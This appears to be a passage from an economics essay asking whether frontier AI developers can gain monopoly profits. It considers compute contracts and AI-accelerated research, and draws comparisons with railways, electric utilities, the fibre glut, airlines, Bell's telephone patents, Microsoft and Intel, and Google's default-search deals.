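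Other start-ups gave up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think these companies had realised that rising costs would leave room for fewer developers.

The youngest company in the table, xAI, was founded in March 2023. Meta was able to return to the frontier because it has enormous advertising revenue and did not depend on AI customers to pay for its research. The frontier therefore looks open to companies that are already rich but much less open to new ones. That may be enough to prevent a monopoly, since any rich company could enter if the profits became large.

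Reaching the frontier is easier than making money there. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business and no sales force for large companies. Three days after releasing Muse Wonder, Meta also released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, that will be good enough for many customers who might otherwise have paid Meta. Meta's return to the frontier shows that a company can catch up technically, but a developer with better ways to reach customers might still keep most of the revenue.

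Pejic thinks the field is narrowing again, to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its flotation and a private sale of shares alongside it, and Pejic argues that access to money largely determines the quality of a company's models. He doubts that OpenAI can raise money on similar terms, because investors would compare its losses with Anthropic's. Anthropic also receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, although that figure omits much of what Google sells as part of other products.

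This forecast is more about finance than technology. OpenAI raised $110 billion privately in February 2026. That would cover about two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, if the losses were all cash and OpenAI had spent none of the money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had problems in the same quarter and that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. So OpenAI is in financial danger but has not fallen behind technically. Even if Pejic is right, two companies would remain, and Meta could join them.

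### Can contracts for computing keep rivals out?

Long-term contracts could close the market even if catching up technically remained cheap, because a dominant company can gain more from keeping a rival out than the rival would gain by entering. In the earlier example of firms A and B, a monopolist made 300, and two firms that shared the market at the same price made 100 each. If one last block of computing were for sale, B would pay up to 100 for it. A would pay up to 200 to keep it from B, even if A had no use for the computing itself.

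This works only if nobody else can supply more computing and A outbids every possible entrant. Neither condition holds today. Companies are building data centres as fast as they can get chips and power, and Patience reports that Microsoft plans to introduce a third generation of its own inference chip in 2027. Huxiu lists agreements for Anthropic to buy computing worth about $115 billion from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $45 billion from Microsoft. These contracts don't seem to give Anthropic control of any supplier, since each also sells computing to others or uses it for its own models.

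The hyperscalers have so far supported developers that compete with them. Google sells computing to Anthropic, and Google's new agent for office work can choose between its own model and Anthropic's for each job. A hyperscaler has a reason to keep several developers in business, because a single dominant one could demand lower prices for computing. A hyperscaler could stop supporting rivals if it expected more profit from its own models than from renting computing to them.

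New companies may find credit a bigger obstacle than existing contracts. Patience reports that rising interest rates led Firmus and AirTrunk to give up or postpone share sales in October 2026, while Lambda obtained a $1 billion loan with a good credit rating. Patience argues that lenders were favouring companies with a creditworthy customer. A data-centre builder therefore needs a tenant such as Microsoft or Anthropic before it can borrow cheaply. A new AI developer without a record of paying its bills would have to put up much more of the money itself.

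### AI that speeds up AI research

The most plausible route to an actual monopoly is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. The developer with the best internal model can improve its next model faster, and that model then speeds up its research further. Korinek and Vipra think the leader could pull far enough ahead to dominate the market, unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly.

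Faster research can widen the gap in ability between two AI developers even when the lead in time stays the same. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and the speed of each one's research depends only on how good its own AI is. The follower reaches each stage three months after the leader, but its models fall further behind in ability because three months brings more progress than before. A three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace if research goes twice as fast, and two and a half years if it goes ten times as fast. A lead of two and a half years might be enough to win nearly every customer.

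The lead grows if only the leader speeds up. If a leader that is three months ahead doubles its pace while its rival does not, it makes two years' progress in one year and ends the year 15 months ahead. This could happen if the leader kept its best model to itself, or used its profits to buy computing power that its rival could no longer afford.

Anthropic is counting on this kind of acceleration. It tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Anthropic also warns in the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. This suggests that Anthropic expects its rivals to be capable of the same thing, so the plan sounds more like a way to keep up with them than a path to monopoly.

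The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

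The estimate is weak evidence on whether Anthropic is pulling away. On METR's main index, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Neither explanation would mean that Anthropic was leaving its rivals behind. Outsiders can't examine the question much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, which is that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy at least some of what makes it faster.

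In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two findings can both be true. If writing code is a fifth of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.2 times as fast. Google DeepMind may also have used AI less than Anthropic did, or measured its effect differently. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

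Epoch AI tested whether models could do the inventive part of research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it had two models try to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This doesn't contradict METR, since a model that can't invent a good method may still save researchers a great deal of time. But it suggests that research still depended on people, who can take what they know to a competitor.

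*Up the Stack*, the essay that expects profit to come from products built on top of the models, argues against a decisive lead mainly on the grounds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier. They did so mostly in years when people did nearly all the research, so their record is weak evidence about a time when AI does much more of it. But a leader would now have to advance faster than at least two rivals that are also using AI to speed up their research, and one of them, Google, designs its own chips and can fund its experiments from advertising.

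## Infrastructure that competition or regulation made unprofitable

Companies in several earlier industries also had to spend enormous sums before they could sell anything, and many earned poor returns for their investors even as customers came to depend on them. Narayanan and Kapur surveyed railways, electricity, telecommunications and airlines, among others, and concluded that the companies that built the capacity rarely captured much of the value it created. The causes differed by industry, and only some of them apply to AI.

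### British railways in the 1840s

In 1847 British investors spent about £44 million building railways, when their government's entire budget was about £50 million. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that the whole boom, known as the Railway Mania, was comparable to investing about $4 trillion in the American economy of 2010. Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied almost all the money.

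Each company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament judged proposals one at a time, without an overall plan for the network. In 1846 it approved 4,538 miles of line, more than the country then had in service.

Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, measured how much competition this created. They took the distances between stations from railway timetables for 1843 and 1850, then removed each stretch of line from the network in turn to see whether passengers could still reach their destination and how much further they would have to travel. The table shows some of their results alongside averages from company accounts, although the 1850 figures for receipts and returns cover only 18 companies.

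| | Established companies, 1843 | Established companies, 1850 | New companies, 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with no alternative on another company's line | 85% | 66% | 82% |
| First-class fare per mile | 2.6 pence | 2.2 pence | 2.2 pence |
| Third-class fare per mile | 1.2 pence | 0.9 pence | 0.9 pence |
| People living in the districts served, per mile of line | 11,761 | 7,013 | 7,636 |
| Yearly receipts per mile | £3,603 | £2,559 | £1,565 |
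| Return on capital | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

Price competition explains only part of the fall in returns. Two-thirds of the established companies' routes still had no rival in 1850. Their fares fell by 15–25%, and an 1844 law requiring a daily train at a penny a mile may account for some of the fall in third-class fares. Receipts per mile fell by 29%, because the companies had also extended into emptier districts and built lines that took traffic from their existing ones.

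Bad forecasts were a major cause of the poor returns. In *The Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko reports that promoters typically promised lines that would cost £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The new lines mostly cost £30,000–40,000 a mile and brought in £1,000–1,500. If running costs took half the revenue, the promised figures implied a return of 5% a year, but the midpoints of the actual ranges imply only about 1.8%, close to the 1.9% in the table.

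Railway companies kept building partly because they feared what their rivals would build. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had the only line from London to Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 passengers could take the Great Western Railway to Basingstoke and use the South Western for only the last 32 miles, which made the journey only about 8 miles longer. Campbell and Turner liken the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In their account, all the companies might have been better off if none had expanded, but a company that did not expand while others did would have done worse. They find that the companies most exposed to competition expanded the most, and that in 1850 larger companies earned higher returns than smaller ones. AI developers face a similar choice when they set their research budgets.

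Dividends fell from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850. Share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the age but that "commercially, they are great failures". They covered their running costs and paid dividends, but returned far less than investors had expected. Passengers did better, making 2.7 times as many journeys in 1850 as in 1842, while the railways' average revenue per passenger journey fell by 23%.

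Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) shows that investors profited from an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, which was about half as large and also wildly speculative. They probably profited because the lines reached the most populous districts first and had few rivals when they opened. Heavy investment in a new technology can therefore be profitable for the first builders even if it ruins those who copy them.

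Railways also faced little competition for local passengers, a protection that AI developers lack. On journeys of under 10 miles in 1850, the best alternative route typically made the trip more than ten times as long, so even a badly run line kept these passengers. On journeys of 100–150 miles, the detour added only 11%. A business buying tokens can usually send its requests to a data centre on another continent with hardly any delay, so AI developers have to compete for nearly every customer, whereas railways had to compete only for long-distance travellers.

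### American railways from rate wars to consolidation

The reference article *The Railroads* reports that American companies laid about 71,000 miles of track in the 1880s and raced to build competing lines in regions that already had plenty. A railway pays the same for its track and debts however little it carries. A line with empty trains therefore gains from carrying freight at any rate above the cost of hauling it, and rival lines between the same cities fought repeated rate wars.

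The companies tried to end these wars by forming pools, agreements to divide traffic or revenue in fixed shares and keep rates up. But a member could win extra freight by secretly offering discounts, and courts would not enforce the agreement. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 then banned pools. An unspoken agreement among AI developers to keep prices up would be just as hard to enforce, because they negotiate private discounts with large customers.

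Railways that went bankrupt usually kept running, so their failure did not relieve their rivals of competition. In 1893 alone, courts put more than 27,000 miles of line, with a capitalisation of almost $2 billion, into receivership, according to Daggett (1908). In receivership, a court-appointed manager keeps the trains running while creditors settle how much they will lose.

Suppose a railroad line cost $10 million, all of it borrowed at 6%, and carries a million tons a year at a running cost of $1 a ton. It needs to charge $1.60 a ton to cover its running cost and interest. If a receivership cancels half the debt, it needs only $1.30, and a solvent competitor that still owes the full amount can't match that price and still pay its interest. The price war gets worse because the bankrupt line keeps running with lower costs. A failed AI developer could have the same effect on its rivals if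 a new owner bought its models and computing capacity cheaply and kept selling its services.

Bankers limited the competition by merging the lines. According to CliffsNotes' *The Railroads*, investment banks such as J. P. Morgan's demanded consolidation in return for further credit. Morgan helped to reorganise several lines after the panic of 1893, including the Erie and the Northern Pacific. By 1906, according to a history published by the University of Groningen, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's 228,000 miles of railway and 85% of railway earnings. They earned almost three times as much per mile as the other railways, presumably in part because they owned the busiest lines.

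By the time the owners had escaped competition, the government was starting to control what railways could charge. The 1887 Act had required rates to be reasonable and just, but Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton CITP says its constraints took effect only about two decades later. According to Burns's *Railroads In The 1900s (1900–1910)*, the rate law of Theodore Roosevelt's and William Howard Taft's presidencies then governed the industry until 1980.

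Much of the benefit went to the railways' customers. Access to distant markets let farmers specialise in the crops that suited their land and made machinery worth buying, and they kept most of the gain after paying for freight. Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate that American railway capital returned 15% a year up to 1860, but that figure includes indirect returns to the rest of the economy, so investors earned less.

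An AI bust could unfold differently because the money comes from a different source. The journalist Thompson points out that government loans and land grants backed the first American transcontinental line, while the richest private companies are paying for most of the AI boom. Google or Microsoft could lose a great deal on AI without going bankrupt, so they would have less need than a failing railway to accept a banker's merger terms and could keep selling at low prices for longer.

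### Electricity and the capped monopoly

From the late 1890s, Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, argued that a city should have one electricity supplier, with a state commission setting its prices. Local distribution is a standard example of a natural monopoly because two suppliers would have to run two sets of wires down every street.

Commissions usually worked out how much a company could collect from its customers with a formula of this kind:

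allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × value of the plant)

Suppose an electric company has $1 billion of plant that lasts 40 years and spends $200 million a year on fuel and staff, and the commission lets it earn 7% a year on the plant. It can collect $295 million a year, made up of $200 million for fuel and staff, $25 million for depreciation and $70 million in profit. If customers would pay $500 million rather than go without electricity, they keep the other $205 million of value. If the company finds a way to save $20 million a year on fuel, the commission will eventually lower its prices to pass the saving on to customers.

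If investors require 7%, this company recovers its costs and makes a normal return but can never make an excess return, even though it is the only seller. Its owners can increase their total profit mainly by building more. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* criticises this system for favouring new wires and power plants over better software and management. According to Phenomenal World (2026), the system also benefited customers, because the guaranteed profit gave companies the confidence to build ahead of demand, which helped to lower prices in the 1950s and 1960s.

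A guaranteed return for local utilities did not protect people who invested in the holding companies that owned them. These holding companies were vulnerable because they had borrowed heavily to buy shares in the utilities. Insull's empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, nearly $50 billion in today's money by Kshirsagar's estimate.

For example, a utility with $100 million of plant earns $7 million a year and pays $3 million of interest on its bonds, which leaves $4 million for shareholders. A holding company buys all the shares for $40 million, using $10 million of its own money and $30 million borrowed at 6%. It receives the $4 million, pays $1.8 million of interest and earns 22% on its own $10 million. If the utility's $7 million of earnings falls by a third, the utility can still pay its bondholders, but the remaining $1.7 million or slightly less doesn't cover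 the holding company's interest, and the holding company defaults.

Companies that build AI data centres with borrowed money face a similar risk. CoreWeave's operating profit, for example, has been too small to cover its interest payments. Such a company can fail even if customers keep paying for AI, and its failure would be weak evidence about whether the computing was useful.

In other respects AI is unlike electricity. No developer owns the only wire into a customer's building, and no commission sets the price of tokens. A commission would also struggle to apply the formula, because it would have to decide how much research spending a developer could charge to its customers. Research is a small cost for an electric company but one of the largest for OpenAI or Anthropic.

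### The optical fibre glut

American companies spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks during the late 1990s boom. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to changes in technology and regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to new competitors, and according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, more than a dozen companies built expensive networks.

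Companies building telecom networks relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows 4,096-fold in three years. If it doubles once a year, it grows eightfold. A network built for the faster growth would have been almost empty at the slower rate.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, forecast traffic sensibly but underestimated its competition. It assumed that traffic would only double each year and that competitors would struggle to get the special fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, as Odlyzko recounts in a mailing-list post, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. But exaggerated forecasts of traffic attracted many competitors, who found the fibre and the ships. Amodei makes a similar assumption when he argues that the cost and difficulty of entry will keep the number of frontier developers at three or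 four.

On land, companies duplicated each other's fibre networks. A telecom consultant told Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, that each company in Washington, D.C., was laying fibre next to what another had put down the month before. The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

Better equipment made the surplus worse. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own data. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, long-distance fibre mileage grew about fivefold and the capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold, while demand grew only about fourfold. Most of the new capacity was potential, since a company had to install more equipment at each end to use it. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the research firm TeleGeography estimated after the crash that only a tenth of the fibres carried traffic and that those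 used only a tenth of their channels, which means companies were using about 1% of what their cables could carry.

Unused fibre holds prices down. If a customer offers more than it costs to install the extra equipment it needs, some owner of an idle cable will take the business. Network owners still objected that analysts should not count unused fibre as supply. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, found Wall Street complaining of a glut while manufacturers predicted a shortage.

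Deseret News reported that the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. Noam (2006) puts the telecommunications industry's debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its stock market value at $4 trillion. Capital investment fell by half, and equipment makers collapsed too.

Some of those manufacturers had lent customers the money to buy from them. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that Lucent offered $8.1 billion of such financing, equal to 24% of its revenue, and wrote off $3.5 billion of it when customers defaulted. By the same measure, Nvidia's investments and financing commitments came to 67% of its yearly revenue in late 2025, although most of that was a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Nvidia's revenue has since grown very quickly. Shares also differ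 from loans, because Nvidia could lose its investment without a customer missing a payment.

AI most resembles fibre in how quickly existing equipment can become more productive. A software improvement that doubles the number of tokens a chip produces increases supply as much as building a second data centre, without any construction. The clearest difference so far is demand. Internet companies used a small fraction of the available fibre, whereas in 2026 customers wanted more computing than suppliers could provide. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September of that year.

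### What survives a bust

Later internet companies got cheap fibre because carriers had bought bankrupt competitors' cables at very low prices. The cables could be used for decades, just as railway track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s and power stations lasted 40 or 50 years. Hecht, in *OSA Centennial Snapshots*, says the breakthroughs in fibre optics and networking from 1996 to 2005 laid the groundwork for the global internet.

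Kshirsagar doubts that AI would leave such a legacy because he expects its chips to be worth little after three years. Nvidia says owners can move older chips from training to less demanding work, but Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that too few buyers have the power, cooling and skills to run them. A new chip also does more work with the same electricity, so in a data centre with a limited power supply it could earn several times as much as an old chip using the same connection.

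He pointed to rents for Nvidia's H100, which had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. But SemiAnalysis figures reported by Parameter show H100 rents rising roughly 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35, even though much better chips were on sale. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old chips at full capacity. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using a typical chip design to train notable models about two years after its release, though this ranged from a few months to six and a half years. Chips can also answer customers' requests long after developers stop training on them.

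But most of this evidence comes from a time of scarcity, and a bankrupt company's creditors would probably be selling its chips during a glut.

The short life of AI chips is bad for their owners, but it would also end a glut sooner. If an industry had twice the capacity it needed, demand stayed flat and everyone stopped building, the surplus would be gone once half the capacity had been retired. Assuming evenly spread ages, that would take two and a half years for chips that last five years and 20 years for railway track that lasts 40. Surviving AI companies might therefore regain some control over prices within a few years, which the railways of the 1850s could not expect. By then, the AI companies would also have to pay for new chips.

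Society might inherit open-weight models rather than hardware. Kshirsagar suggests that they could play the part that cheap fibre played after 2001. A published model doesn't wear out, but it would fall behind if nobody paid to train the next one.

### Airlines

Airlines have struggled for much longer than fibre companies did. Narayanan and Kapur say that commercial aviation has destroyed investors' capital for eight decades, and give its thin net margins as the reason. Margins can't establish this without figures for the capital airlines use. If an airline needs a dollar of shareholders' money for each dollar of yearly sales, a 3% margin gives shareholders a poor return of 3%. If it needs only 25 cents because it leases its aircraft, the same margin gives them 12%.

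The economics of a flight make airlines' low returns easy to understand. Suppose a flight costs $20,000 to operate, plus $20 per passenger. An airline that expects to sell 100 of its 200 seats must charge $220 to break even. Shortly before departure, it gains by selling an empty seat for anything above $20, because the seat can't be sold after takeoff. Airlines try to limit such discounts to people who would not otherwise fly, but a rival with empty seats on the same route will offer the discounts to everyone.

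Computing capacity is as perishable as an airline seat, because nobody can sell an idle hour on a chip later. But a developer can use that hour for research, while an airline has no comparable use for an empty seat.

Rival airlines can also move aircraft to an unusually profitable route within months, which railways could never do with their track. They still need landing slots, and most passengers choose only among airlines that serve a convenient airport. An AI developer can enter a new market without moving anything, so high profits in one country or industry should attract competitors even faster. The main exceptions are markets with restrictions on where data may go or customers who distrust foreign suppliers.

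Aircraft last for decades, so a bankrupt airline's fleet soon returns to service under another name and keeps fares low. Passengers and the businesses that depend on travel gained much of what the airlines' investors lost. AI chips would leave the market sooner than aircraft do.

### Competition or regulation?

Narayanan and Kapur mainly blame competition for the low returns in these industries, while Kshirsagar mainly blames regulation. The disagreement matters for AI because frontier developers face plenty of competition but no limits on their prices. They should expect similarly low returns if competition was the main cause, but might avoid them if it was regulation.

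The order of events suggests that competition, rather than regulation, caused the busts. American railways went bankrupt in 1893, more than a decade before the government could effectively control their rates. In Britain, Parliament reduced returns mainly by authorising too many competing lines. Fibre prices collapsed soon after deregulation let new companies in. In all three cases, companies had also built far more than customers would pay for, so they were competing for revenue that was already too small.

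Regulation better explains what happened after competition weakened. The seven railway groups of 1906 and the local electric companies had the market power to charge more, but government commissions limited how much they could charge. Neither explanation fits airlines well. American regulators controlled fares and routes until 1978, so if Narayanan and Kapur are right about eight decades of poor returns, investors did badly both with and without those controls.

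Kshirsagar asks why owners of infrastructure could not take a larger share of what their customers gained, even after the owners had merged. He gives three reasons. Railways and electric companies charged regulated prices, could not see which customers were using their services most profitably, and lacked the skills to go into farming or manufacturing themselves. Hyperscalers, by contrast, can tell which AI applications are growing by the requests those applications send, and they already sell software that competes with them.

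Kshirsagar's contrast is a little overstated. Railways commonly charged more per ton for valuable goods than for cheap ones, so they also tried to take a share of what their customers gained. And the price of a token, like that of a kilowatt-hour, is usually the same however much the customer earns from it. Without a legal limit, a developer can raise that price, but only as far as competition allows. Kshirsagar's point is strongest where customers can't easily leave, because a supplier that knows their business and faces no price limit could then take much of what they gain.

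A dominant AI developer could face government limits on its prices, which is a problem for anyone counting on monopoly to repay the investment in AI. American railways and electric companies both became concentrated, and governments limited their prices, either afterwards or in exchange for allowing a monopoly. An AI developer might still have time to profit before such limits took effect. Nearly two decades passed between the first federal law regulating railways and effective control of their rates, and a data centre would replace its chips at least three times in that period.

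## Technologies in which market power paid investors

Investors in some equally expensive technologies did far better than those who paid for railways or fibre. In their survey of infrastructure industries, Narayanan and Kapur found two partial exceptions to the pattern of thin margins, cloud computing and chip fabrication. The early telephone, the personal computer and web search also made some investors rich. In all five cases the profits came from market power, but that power had different sources. Some sources allowed several companies to profit, and others allowed only one.

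### Bell's patents

In 1879 the Boston investors who owned Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents settled with the telegraph giant Western Union. According to *Telephomania* (2014), Western Union kept the telegraph and left the telephone to them. Nobody else could legally sell telephone service until the two basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894.

*The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* (Richard Gabel, 1969) puts Bell's average return under the patents at almost 46% a year. The company charged high prices, mostly served businesses within a mile of its exchanges, and grew slowly. Then hundreds of independent companies entered the market.

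| | Bell under its patents | Bell with competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on investment | almost 46% | about 8% (1900–06) |
| Yearly growth in telephones | 6.3% (1885–94) | 21.5% (1895–1906) |
| Yearly price of a business line where rivals entered | $78.65 (1894) | $41.25 (1909) |

Competition ended Bell's enormous excess return, but the company probably still made a normal one, even though the independents had 3.0 million telephones by 1907 and Bell had 3.1 million. Good railway bonds paid less than 4% in those years, so a return of 8% would have satisfied many investors. Bell's returns varied widely between places, though. In 1902 it was the only supplier in 414 of the larger towns and cities and faced a rival in 451. *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition* (Nix and Gabel, 1993) reports that Bell ran its exchanges at a loss from 1894 to 1913 in Indiana, Ohio and Illinois, where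 the independents were strongest.

Prices also fell where Bell had no rival. Its business rates dropped by 47% in those towns and by 48% in towns with competition. Theodore Vail, who became Bell's president in 1907, took this as proof that the company's own cost savings had lowered prices. Richard Gabel replied that Bell had made no comparable savings while its patents protected it. The threat of entry may have been enough to make Bell cut rates in towns that no independent had yet reached.

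In large cities, Bell preferred to meter calls, which was more profitable but unpopular with customers. This made entry easier for the independents, which sold unlimited local calls for a flat fee. When Bell announced metering in Rochester, New York, in 1886, almost all its subscribers gave up their telephones, and the city went essentially without service for 18 months. Nix and Gabel compared 25 large cities in 1912 and found that the share of Bell's customers on metered service was about 1.3 percentage points lower for each extra point of market share the independents held. AI developers took a similar risk in 2026 when they moved large customers from flat fees to charges per token.

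Bell regained control through its long-distance network, its access to capital and takeovers. It refused to connect many independents to its lines, so some businesses had to pay for two telephones to reach everyone. In 1899 the independents tried to build a long-distance network, but their financial backer withdrew at the request of the banker J. P. Morgan, and the plan collapsed. A banking group that included Morgan's firm took control of Bell in 1907 and brought in Vail, who bought up independents instead of trying to outbuild them. By 1912 Bell had 5.1 million telephones and the independents had 3.6 million. In *Competition in a Network Industry* (1994), the economist David Gabel calls Bell's response predatory and argues that it worked because regulation and imperfect capital markets prevented challengers from entering every market at once.

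In 1913 Bell, by then known as AT&T, promised the government that it would stop buying competitors and would connect its network to theirs. Congress allowed mergers again in 1921, partly because many independents were close to bankruptcy and wanted to sell. By then Vail had accepted public control of prices as the alternative to competition. AT&T paid a dividend of $9 a share every year from 1922 until the late 1950s, which gave investors a steady income but far lower returns than in the patent years. Microwave radio eventually allowed rivals to carry long-distance calls without duplicating AT&T's wires, as American Heritage explains, and an antitrust settlement broke up the company in 1984.

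### Microsoft, Intel and the computer makers

IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Both suppliers were free to sell to other companies, and Compaq and many others soon made computers that ran the same programs. By 1999 the companies' profits had diverged widely.

| Company | Main products | Revenue | Net profit | Profit per dollar of revenue |
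|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (year to June 1999) | Operating systems and office software | $19.7 billion | $7.8 billion | 39 cents |
| Intel | Processors | $29.4 billion | $7.3 billion | 25 cents |
| Dell (year to January 2000) | Computers | $25.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 7 cents |
| Compaq | Computers | $38.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 1.5 cents |

The difference came from compatibility with existing software. Suppose an office has spent $1,000 per desk on programs that run only on Windows, Microsoft's operating system, and on training people to use them. If Compaq charges $50 more than Dell for a similar computer, the office can buy from Dell and keep using the same programs. If another operating system costs $50 less than Windows, switching would save the office $50 per desk, but it would lose the use of $1,000 worth of programs and training. Microsoft can therefore keep the office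 as a customer without matching its rival's price, as Compaq would have to.

Software companies strengthened Microsoft's position by writing programs for Windows. If nine out of ten computers run Windows, a program written for it can reach nine times as many buyers as one written for the alternatives. The wider choice of programs then attracts more buyers to Windows, which gives software companies more reason to write for it. A newcomer needs both buyers and software companies at once, and a better operating system is not enough to attract them.

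Intel had less protection, because AMD sold processors that ran the same programs. Intel also relied on its lead in manufacturing and suffered when it lost that lead. In 2024 it made a net loss of $18.8 billion. Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers has lasted for more than 30 years. An American appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly, but overturned an order to split up the company. Smartphones probably limited Microsoft more than the courts did, since most of them run neither Windows nor programs written for it.

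A company with a low margin could still earn a high return if it needed little capital. Dell did this with a profit of 7 cents per dollar of sales, because it built computers to order and held very little inventory. An AI developer can't easily copy this while it has to pay for research and commit to computing capacity years ahead.

AI models are currently more like PCs than like Windows, because a customer can keep its application and change the model behind it, much as an office could keep its programs and change from Compaq to Dell. Narayanan and Kapur consider the plugins that other companies have built for Anthropic's Claude too thin to hold customers. They think customers' private data has more potential to do so. Companies have mostly refused to let developers train on their records and working methods, but one company in each sector might agree if the terms were good enough. The developer's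 model would then improve at that sector's work, which could attract more customers and more data. For now, Nvidia is the nearest equivalent to Intel in AI, because programmers have written so much AI software for its chips.

### Google and the price of being the default

When Google was founded in 1998, Yahoo already had a large web search audience, but Google attracted users with better results. Google's first contract with Apple, in 2002, was not exclusive and included no revenue sharing. Around 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it on Apple's computers, so it offered Apple $10 million plus half of the advertising revenue from searches on those computers. In return, Apple would make Google the default search engine, which a browser uses unless the user chooses another.

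The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) records how profitable Google's position became. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. From 2014 to 2021 its gross margin on search and some related products was between 76% and 82% each year, while its advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion to more than $146 billion.

Google spent much more on defending this position than on running the search engine. In 2021 it paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion for default placement, almost four times all its other search-specific costs. Those other costs must have been about $7 billion, or 5% of its advertising revenue. Even if search also used costly equipment and staff that Google counted elsewhere, it did not need nine-tenths of the market to recover its investment, and its monopoly produced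 excess returns.

Microsoft's failure to win Apple's business shows how a dominant seller can outbid a rival that offers a larger share of its revenue. In 2015 Microsoft offered Apple 90% of the revenue from its search engine, Bing, which it expected to total a little under $20 billion over five years. Even 100% would have been worth about $22 billion. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same period, from a smaller percentage of much higher revenue. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive responsible, thought Bing was a worse search engine than Google and "horrible at monetizing advertising". Microsoft also discussed selling Bing to Apple.

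Searches also provide data that improve the search engine. The District Court cites a comparison of the 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, of which 93% were typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. A search engine with few users therefore has little evidence about which results people want for unusual searches. Default placement gave Google more of this data. Better results and higher revenue then helped it win the next contract. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive contracts and had used it to charge more for text advertisements than a competitive market would allow.

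### How AI changed the Google case

In that ruling, Mehta said AI might transform search someday, "but not anytime soon", as quoted by MLex. A year later, in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that AI had changed the course of the case. Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have looked up on a search engine. He found the market for generative AI "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plenty of capital and constant changes in which product was best.

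This finding made the remedy milder. The government had asked for a ban on nearly all of Google's payments for search placement. Mehta accepted the reasoning behind a ban but refused to impose one, partly because it could have hurt the phone and browser companies that receive the money. He also thought AI companies were in a better position to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Investors had once avoided search but were now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on products that could threaten it.

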